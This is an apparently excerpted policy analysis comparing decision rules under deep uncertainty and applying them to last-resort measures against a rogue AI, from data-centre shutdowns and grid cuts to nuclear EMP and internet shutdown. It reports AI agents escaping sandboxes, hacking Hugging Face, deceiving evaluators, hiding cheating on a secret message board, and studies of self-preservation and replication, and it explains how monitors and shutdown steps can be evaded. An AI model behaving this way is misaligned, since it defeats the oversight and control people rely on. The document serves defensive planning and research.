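Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, imagined a town whose growth pollutes its lake. If phosphorus passes some threshold, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way, but nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. They compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches:

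- giving up some expected benefit in order to depend less on assumptions
- doing well enough over a wide range of futures
- keeping options open

The three robust approaches led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these strategies may be preferable to the strategy with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough options.

*Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise for ENGS 199.20, rebuilds the model. The instructor could not reproduce all the original results, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and gains about 0.1 from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Once phosphorus passes the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 a year. The best evidence suggests a threshold of about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

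Given that evidence, the best strategy starts by adding 0.31 a year, which raises phosphorus above 0.4 within a year. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy. Even if the town then stopped polluting, phosphorus would settle at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, still above the threshold, so the damage would be irreversible.

A cautious strategy that starts with almost no pollution does worse than the best-evidence strategy by 8 if the threshold is 0.9, but better by 293 if it is 0.3. If those were the only two possibilities, the town should follow the best-evidence strategy only if it thought 0.9 at least 37 times as likely as 0.3. The test of doing well enough leads to a similar conclusion. If a regret of up to 12 is acceptable, the cautious strategy passes at every threshold in the exercise, and the best-evidence strategy fails when the threshold is below 0.6.

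### Climate policy

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) used an economic model of climate change in which warming might shut down a major system of Atlantic currents. They varied four inputs: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether the currents are sensitive to warming at all. This gave 2,662 equally likely futures.

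The first method maximises expected utility. The other two give extra weight to the worst 1 per cent of futures. One averages utility in those futures with the expected utility, and the other sets a minimum for utility in those futures.

| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | about 15% | about 40% |
| Worst 1 per cent only | over 20% | about 80% |

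The two mixed criteria produced almost the same set of policies, with cuts between these extremes. Some of those policies did much better than the expected-utility policy in the worst futures and only slightly worse on average. Past a certain point, though, doing slightly better in the worst futures meant doing much worse on average.

McInerney and colleagues used the worst 1 per cent of futures because the single worst one depended on how many the computer sampled. Extreme values are rare but have no clear upper limit, so a larger sample tends to contain a worse one. An analyst who applies maximin to a simulation can therefore change the answer just by sampling more futures.

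The value of information also depended on the decision rule. Under expected utility, learning in 2075 whether the currents are sensitive to warming would hardly change the policy, because the threshold had little influence on it. Someone who cares only about the worst futures would also keep cutting emissions whatever they learned, because those futures come mainly from a highly sensitive climate. But for a policy between the two, McInerney and colleagues valued the knowledge at about 20 per cent of a year's world output, or $12 trillion. Advisers who agree on the probabilities may therefore disagree about whether to investigate before using a last resort because they use different decision rules.

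*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied RDM and info-gap theory to emission policies with the same kind of threshold. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. They differ in the order of the analysis, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise probabilities.

Sniedovich reviewed a draft of that study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. The draft compared four strategies across 2,662 futures, so he asked why anyone would examine only the neighbourhood of a best estimate when a computer could easily check every strategy in every future. This is a good objection whenever the list of futures is short. The draft also described both methods as ways to summarise trade-offs, not to rank the options strictly, so it is hard to say exactly how far the methods agreed.

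The newest comparison found a larger difference. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 climate-economy models from published components, found the best policy for each and tested each policy in all 100 models. Minimax regret selected a policy that ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When they instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, net emissions reached zero nearly 30 years later.

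They explain the gap by the difference in regret between emitting too much and emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

That may not be the whole explanation, because a policy that minimised average regret also reached zero in 2050. If regret is measured as lost welfare and every model counts equally, minimising average regret also maximises average welfare. Some of the 30-year gap may therefore come from other differences, such as the unit of regret or the list of policies. The regret rules chose from the 100 candidates, while Rennels and colleagues calculated the expected-welfare policy separately.

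### Why a last resort is a harder case

In these studies, people can choose any level of pollution or of emission cuts and change it later. McInerney and colleagues' two extreme policies were only a little over five percentage points apart in 2015, so a government could have started between them and adjusted as it learned more. That kind of compromise isn't possible with a measure that works only at full scale and only once.

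In these models, people who worry more about bad outcomes want larger emissions cuts, because cuts always reduce warming. But a last resort can fail and add to the disaster, so someone who fears the worst outcome may refuse to use it.

If the measure were certain to stop a real threat, expected value, maximin, minimax regret, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and info-gap theory would all favour acting. If it might fail as before but would also destroy ordinary defences that have a 0.3 chance of stopping the threat, all five would favour holding back. They disagree in the original example because the measure might fail and there are no defences to lose.

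According to *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, two rules usually rank a pair of options the same way if the rules are similar or if one option does better in nearly every future. The rules are likely to disagree when they are very different and each option does better in some futures. The example fits this second description, because neither option dominates the other. McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como and flood protection on an imaginary river, and the results supported it.

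The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, partly because they share authors. Lempert, who helped develop RDM, co-wrote the lake study and both 2012 climate studies, and Klaus Keller co-wrote those two climate studies and the 2026 one. More importantly, a simulation shows which policy does well in the model, not which method leads to better decisions in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too young to have a track record, especially for policies whose effects take decades to appear. Evidence that older methods have failed doesn't show that RDM would have done better.

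### The verdicts in the example

The table gives each rule's verdict for the original numbers: a threatened loss of 100, a measure that adds 20, p = 0.5, e = 0.6 and no ordinary defences.

| Rule | Recommendation | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Act | p below 0.33, e below 0.40, or a chance above 0.20 that the defences the measure destroys would have worked |
| Choosing whatever will probably turn out better | Hold back | p × e above 0.5 |
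| Maximin | Hold back | Certainty that the measure would stop a real threat |
| Gardiner's limited maximin | Does not apply | It would apply if one option had an acceptable worst outcome |
| Minimax regret | Act | A loss from the measure above 50, or any realistic chance that it destroys defences that would have worked |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, with p from 0.2 to 0.8 and e from 0.3 to 0.8 | Act | Lowest credible e below 0.25, or highest credible p below 0.67 |
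| Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, with the two ministries' estimates of p | Act | e below about 0.26 |
| Steel's precautionary principle, for threats of a loss of 50 or more | Act | A standard of harm that the measure also meets |
| Farber's weighted average, applied to expected losses | Act if the weight on the worst case is above 0.5 | A weight below 0.5 |
| Counting the futures in which each option is better | Hold back, narrowly | Narrower ranges for p and e |
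| RDM, with new options allowed | Prepare, investigate, then decide | A chance above 40% that the delay halves efficacy |
| Info-gap theory | Act if the largest acceptable expected loss is below 79, otherwise hold back | A different limit, or a different view of how uncertain e is compared with p |

Several of the rules in this table depend on whether p × e is above 0.2 and differ mainly in which values of p and e they use, so it would be a mistake to decide by majority. Anyone could also change the majority by adding another variant.

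The right-hand column is more useful. Many of the verdicts in favour of acting depend on efficacy, which has the least evidence behind it of any number. If the advisers decide that 0.6 was too optimistic and instead use a base rate of about 0.1 for an untried remedy, then expected value, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the Klibanoff method and info-gap theory all favour holding back. Minimax regret and Steel's principle still favour acting, but only because they don't depend on efficacy, so a government should not use a last resort based on those two alone.

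### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what people know and how long they have.

| What people know | Method | Time needed once the inputs are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities with good evidence behind them | Expected value | Minutes |
| Several estimates, each with serious support | Expected value for each, then Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule if the answers differ | Minutes |
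| One good estimate, the rough size of its errors and a fixed requirement | Info-gap theory | Hours |
| A usable model but no agreed probabilities | RDM | Weeks or months |
| Only a list of possible outcomes | None of these on its own | |

Expected value is a sensible place to start even under deep uncertainty, because it is quick to calculate and shows which numbers matter. It should be the sole basis for the decision only if the probabilities are well supported or every serious estimate is on the same side of the threshold. Lempert and other developers of RDM accept relying on expected value for well-defined risks, in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote.

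McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their comparison because, like Sniedovich, they think it measures only local robustness. Jim Hall, who led the comparison with RDM, had earlier assumed with a colleague that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. If that is true of a particular problem, people have a reason to concentrate on the values near their estimate.

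If nobody has done an RDM analysis in advance, a government with two days to decide can still ask what would have to be true for each option to fail.

McPhail and colleagues also suggest matching the rule to the kind of outcome that matters. A city that must not run out of water needs a fixed standard, while one that worries about building too much should look at regret. They advise giving more weight to bad scenarios when failure would be more serious. This advice helps less with a last resort, because a mistake in either direction could be very serious.

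When people know only the possible outcomes, they should spend the available time estimating rough limits for p and e. In the example, if the threat has at most an even chance of being real and the remedy has at most a one in three chance of working, the product of p and e is below 0.2, so the government should hold back. If p is at least 0.6 and e is at least 0.4, the product is above 0.2 and acting has the lower expected loss.

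### When the methods conflict

If two methods conflict, analysts should first check that they used the same options, losses and probabilities. A conflict between expected value with e at 0.6 and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with e at 0.2 is about the evidence for the remedy, so testing one component might settle it, but arguing about decision theory would not.

One possible better option is the earlier staged plan, which costs 4 and checks only the threat. Suppose that, for the same 4, the government could also find out whether the remedy would work, and that nothing gets worse in the meantime. The lowest number in each row is best.

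| | Hold back | Act now | Prepare and check the threat | Prepare and check both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 50 | 40 | 34 | 30 |
| Highest credible expected loss | 80 | 76 | 76 | 65 |
| Largest regret | 80 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Largest loss | 100 | 120 | 124 | 104 |

Checking only the threat doesn't end the disagreement, because the government could still use a remedy that fails. Checking both the threat and the remedy is best by every measure except the largest loss. Its largest loss is only 4 more than that of holding back, and the difference is the amount spent on preparation. It is also the most robust option in info-gap theory for any limit between 30 and about 96. This supports Lempert and Collins's point that robust strategies depend on having enough options.

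In practice, nobody can be certain that an untested remedy will work, and a real threat may grow during the checks. Even so, the plan's expected loss would stay below that of acting now if preparation and delay together added less than 14 to it.

Sometimes there is no time to check anything and no better option. If the methods still conflict when people agree on the evidence, people disagree about how much weight the worst outcomes deserve. McInerney and colleagues did not say which criterion is best, because they thought analysts should explain the trade-offs and leave that judgement to decision-makers. Advisers could tell ministers that using the last resort has the lower expected loss, provided it has at least a 40 per cent chance of working, but that its worst case is worse than that of not using it. Ministers who then used it might have good reasons, but they couldn't say that the analysis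 had left them no choice.

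## What can be done against an AI system out of control

In the example, there is only one measure, with one level of effectiveness and one level of harm. Against a real AI system out of control, a government would have a range of measures, from pausing one program to setting off nuclear weapons in space. The more drastic the measure, the less evidence there is that it would work.

### The ladder

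*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the responses available inside the United States as a ladder with six rungs. The last column below, which is not part of the ladder, shows what people would have to do if the alarm turned out to be false.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough | Nothing to undo |
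| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Restore access |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control | Restart it, after an interruption for its users |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Restart it, after an interruption for all its customers |
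| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Network companies, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough | Reconnect it |
| 6. Cut the site off from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad | Reconnect it, though damage from the outage may remain |

Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last because they consider it the least precise and most damaging step. It becomes relevant only when the earlier steps fail, which could happen because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, or has lost control of its own security systems. People may also disagree for too long about whether they have lost control of the AI system. A capable system might cause several of these failures itself, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

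That makes the rungs much less independent than they look. Suppose each of the first five has a 0.3 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail about once in 400 cases. Now suppose that one system in ten is so capable that each rung fails against it with probability 0.9, while each fails against the others with probability 0.23. Each rung's average chance of failing is still about 0.3, but all five now fail in 6 per cent of cases, and 99 per cent of those cases involve a very capable system. A government that reaches the sixth rung should therefore expect to face such a system, and should estimate how well a power cut would work against it rather than against an average one.

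### Evidence from the milder steps

Monitoring has the best evidence, because AI companies already use it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Automated monitors examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. They caught 8 attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. A single check would therefore have caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks on average. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the detection rate for real misbehaviour could be quite different. The research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

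An incident in July 2026 showed how detection can fail. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals.

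Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that four days later OpenAI asked the platform to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident. A developer can't shut down a model to stop an attack if it doesn't know its own model is the attacker.

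OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that when a monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Pausing by default is sensible because a false alarm means only some lost work, but the same default would be much worse for a regional power cut.

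Shutting down a model is easy if its developer controls the computers it runs on. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the journalist Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but called doing the same worldwide "almost impossible". He also doubted that companies would use a switch, since a shutdown interrupts their business and helps their competitors. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could also disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one.

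### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues base the case for a power cut on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. They do not base it on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in such an emergency. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The developer of the original model cannot shut the agent down, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

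They conclude that even in this case American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, and disconnection from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

Before cutting the power, officials would have to find the machines running the system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites where a system could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. If the system could move to other computers faster than officials could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not work.

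Data centres also have backup power. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, describes three large transfers of demand to backup power in Virginia: about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024, the same amount in February 2025 and about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. All three were accidental. In the last one, a mechanical failure disabled a single high-voltage line, and the data centres' own equipment responded to the disturbance by switching to backup.

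Data centres can run on backup power for a long time. In the 2024 event, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, according to Power Magazine, because protective equipment typically keeps a data centre on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. Data centres ran on backup for several days after a substation fire in 2025, according to Gottlieb's newsletter article *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environmental agency. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

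Cutting the grid connection alone might therefore do nothing to the AI system for hours or days. If officials cut power to the whole region, homes and businesses would lose it immediately while the data centre kept running. At first, the blackout would weaken the ordinary defences and have almost no effect on the AI system.

Disconnecting only the data centre would spare the neighbours, and the grid could probably cope. On 22 July 2026 PJM lost nearly 4 per cent of its demand without warning. Voltage and frequency swung sharply because power stations were producing more than people were using, but operators restored the balance within nine minutes. A larger disconnection would be riskier. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns grid operators that even routine faults can make large amounts of data-centre demand disappear at once. Operators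 who knew a shutdown was coming could at least reduce generation beforehand.

### Narrow and broad switches

A physical measure can be less drastic than a digital one, although the ladder may suggest otherwise. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows why. It sorts interventions by level, from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. At every level, people can intervene narrowly or broadly. On a network, they can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, they can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Disconnecting one chip would probably do far less damage than withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

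Each level also has what Feldgoise and colleagues call "intervention owners", the people technically able to carry out the shutdown, who may not be those who developed or own the technology. Before anyone gives an order, somebody has to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would stop it, who controls that action and how to check that it worked.

What can be done depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its developer noticing, people may need several broader measures at once. Checking whether a measure has worked is also harder than in a refinery, where an operator can see whether a valve has closed. An AI system that shows no activity may have stopped or may be running somewhere else.

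Controls built into AI chips could let people stop a system without finding it, as long as the system depended on those chips and the controls were in place before the emergency. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could stop working unless it received an authorised message every minute. Axios reports that existing versions of such controls would need stronger protection against tampering, and that countries with advanced chips would have to coordinate.

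A kill switch could also create a new danger, because a mechanism that can stop a country's advanced chips could stop them by mistake or on an attacker's orders. Any estimate of q, the chance that the measure causes a catastrophe, should include these possibilities. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the effort to make kill switches compulsory, though its title overstates the risk.

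### Measures with global reach

An American power cut would not stop an AI system that had spread around the world. Vermeer examined three measures that might still work: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet and specialised AI tools. He chose them because the United States could conceivably use them on its own, quickly and with global effect. He assumed that officials had already found the threat to be likely, imminent and catastrophic, so in terms of the example, he took a high p as given and examined e.

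**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space can produce a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Vermeer argued that this would be a viable response only if all of the following were true:

- the pulse would damage enough of the electronics that the AI depends on
- enough suitable weapons and delivery vehicles were available
- the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it
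- other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate

The first assumption is highly uncertain. Damage depends on the strength of the field, the length and direction of the wires, the design of each device and whether it is switched on. Buildings also weaken the field. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth, and Vermeer thought that large computing facilities might be especially well shielded. The pulse may be more effective against power lines, because longer wires pick up more energy, so it could bring down the grid and leave many of the computers intact.

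The Electric Power Research Institute has exposed single devices and protective equipment to strong fields. But Vermeer saw "no practical way to resolve" the doubt about what a pulse would do to a whole country's electronics. A full test would do the same irreversible damage as an attack. A test over one region would do that damage there, might provoke retaliation and would still leave doubt about regions with different buildings and equipment.

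The number of weapons needed is also a problem. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A government that needed to hit only a few known sites would probably have enough weapons. But if it knew the sites, other responses, such as cutting their power, would probably do less damage and carry less risk of nuclear war.

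An **internet shutdown** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considered interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic or the directory that turns website names into addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Either kind of interference would require one government to gain control of many organisations at once, some of them in other countries. It would also work only if the AI depended on services designed for human convenience, which Vermeer thought might be unrealistic for a very capable system.

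He considered it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links. Disconnecting the busiest links might still slow the AI down, but the shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run other infrastructure.

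People could reverse a shutdown of this kind, but not all the harm it had done. Even a completely successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise that work without the internet.

**Specialised AI tools.** Vermeer discussed two speculative kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI. Either tool would have to be able to compete with a very capable opponent, and the hunter/killer would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspected that these requirements might be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter/killer under control could make it too weak to win. However, its operators could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing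 power.

Vermeer thought these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive. They might still be hard to undo. Ideally, digital vermin would have a built-in off switch, but he called this optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without one, people might be unable to get rid of the vermin after the crisis.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, because each depends on assumptions that would be hard to meet even if the threat were clear and officials accepted enormous damage. He suggested using them in layers, starting with AI tools and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Layering would help less against an AI that could defeat several layers, and the layers could also interfere with one another. A hunter/killer AI would need the networks that an internet shutdown closes and the computers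 that a pulse could destroy.

### How much damage containment does

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts measures by how much infrastructure people would have to shut down.

| Class | What people shut down or restrict | Likely damage from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single system, or at most one data centre | No serious disruption to infrastructure |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Severe economic damage, possibly a breakdown of supply chains |
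| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people through medical care, food and water |

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. If shutting down one data centre isn't enough, the AI has probably spread to many sites, so a government is unlikely to need to shut down just two or three.

He proposes that a class of measures should become available once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This is a useful first check, but it leaves out the chance that the measures fail. In the example, a measure that causes a loss of 20 is worth using only if the threatened loss is above 67.

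He also treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance. AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow might cause an accidental loss of control. He recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Against an AI system that is actively resisting, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

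Nobody has carried out a Class 2 shutdown, but large accidents give some idea of the damage one could do. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some areas had no power for four days. A joint U.S.-Canadian government task force reported estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

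A deliberate national shutdown would probably cost far more than either accident. The people who repaired the damage in 2003 and 2024 could rely on working power, phones and computers elsewhere. A long shutdown would also exhaust the reserves that make a short one bearable, such as generator fuel, food and medicine.

### Removing the threat before lifting containment

How long a shutdown has to last depends on whether people can get rid of the AI. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from growing, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials restore power and networks after containment alone, surviving copies can start running again. The government then faces the same threat after a shutdown that has already done its own damage, and the AI may have learned from it.

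The search for surviving copies could take a long time, and the damage grows each day. Suppose the measure in the example causes a loss of 2 a day. After ten days the total is 20, the figure used so far. With the other numbers at their best estimates, acting has the lower expected loss only if the total stays below 30, so a government that expects the search to take more than 15 days should not use the measure.

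If the government is still searching on day 15, it can't recover the 30 it has already lost, so it should compare the losses from more days disconnected with the danger of reconnecting too early. Continuing may be the right choice even if starting was a mistake.

Preparation can make the shutdown less damaging. Gruetzemacher wants governments to plan for food, medicine and power during a shutdown, partly because leaders who expect manageable damage are more likely to act when they need to. In the example, halving the daily loss would extend the limit from 15 days to 30. He also thinks a hunter/killer AI would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, since it couldn't quickly cut off the infrastructure that the rogue AI depends on.

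Even a successful search might not prove that every copy was gone. The surest remedy Gruetzemacher describes is to leave some containment in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and networks. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage came close to threatening human survival. Although reconnecting a cable takes minutes, a shutdown becomes irreversible in practice if nobody dares to reconnect it or if a country has to rebuild its networks first.

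## Deciding whether an AI threat justifies an untested measure

The less reliable a remedy is, the surer a government has to be of the threat before using it. The most drastic measures against an AI system are unreliable, so the decision depends heavily on p, the probability that the threat is real. The evidence about p comes from experiments, real incidents and expert opinion, and none of it gives officials a number they could put straight into the formula.

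### Experiments on AI systems

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three team members separately judged how well each study measured a property, how much of the property it covered and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. In the paper, "weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the property but has serious limitations, and "speculative" means that the evidence is very poor or contradictory.

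| Property | Studies | Judgement | Range, from strict to lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
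| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training measures success) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
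| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They did not combine the eight judgements into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

For a last resort, replication may matter most, because a developer can usually stop a system that stays on the developer's own computers. One of the two studies of replication found evidence for it, but the other found that models fell short on the tasks it requires. Neither showed a system copying itself and surviving without human help against realistic obstacles.

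The evidence covers only models available up to mid-2025, and some of it may already be out of date. Uuk and colleagues found situational awareness weakly implausible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Better experiments may not settle the matter, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties could be too dangerous to run, just as nobody can responsibly test the remedy at full scale.

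Uuk and colleagues seem right to recommend sustained investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. Steel's precautionary principle holds the threat and the remedy to the same standard of evidence, so weakly plausible evidence would also be a poor basis for a drastic measure. The evidence that a nuclear explosion in space could black out a country is at least as good as the evidence for loss of control.

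### Incidents in 2026

Real incidents partly answer the objection that models misbehave only in artificial experiments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) summarises an international scientific panel's brief, which described how OpenAI's agents behaved between May and July 2026, during events that included the Hugging Face break-in. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models had set up a secret message board to share ideas for cheating.

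On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists press reports of break-ins by Google's and Meta's models.

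*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the Hugging Face attack the first real case of loss of control. It doesn't meet the definition used here, because people regained control with modest losses. Uuk and colleagues describe a more detailed scale proposed by Charlotte Stix and co-authors. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control is severe but stoppable, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to stop. The incidents so far look like deviations, or at worst bounded cases, whereas a last resort is meant for strict ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that newer research gives evidence about particular capabilities, but not evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control.

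### Expert estimates

Many experts take the danger seriously, but their estimates vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

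The answers depend on whom researchers ask and how. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that rewording a question can also change the results substantially.

AI models agree with one another about existential risk from AI much more than researchers do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 per cent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. A government that consulted several models in an emergency could mistake their agreement for a consensus of independent experts, although the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

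The survey figures are estimates of the risk from everything AI might ever do, while p is the probability that one particular threat will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. Someone who puts the long-run risk at 5 per cent could reasonably put p at 90 per cent after finding an AI system in control of several countries' power stations, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could still put p near zero for a model that leaks a password.

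### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials may also have to act before they know who or what is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise about such a case. Each group of 11 to 14 players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

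In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

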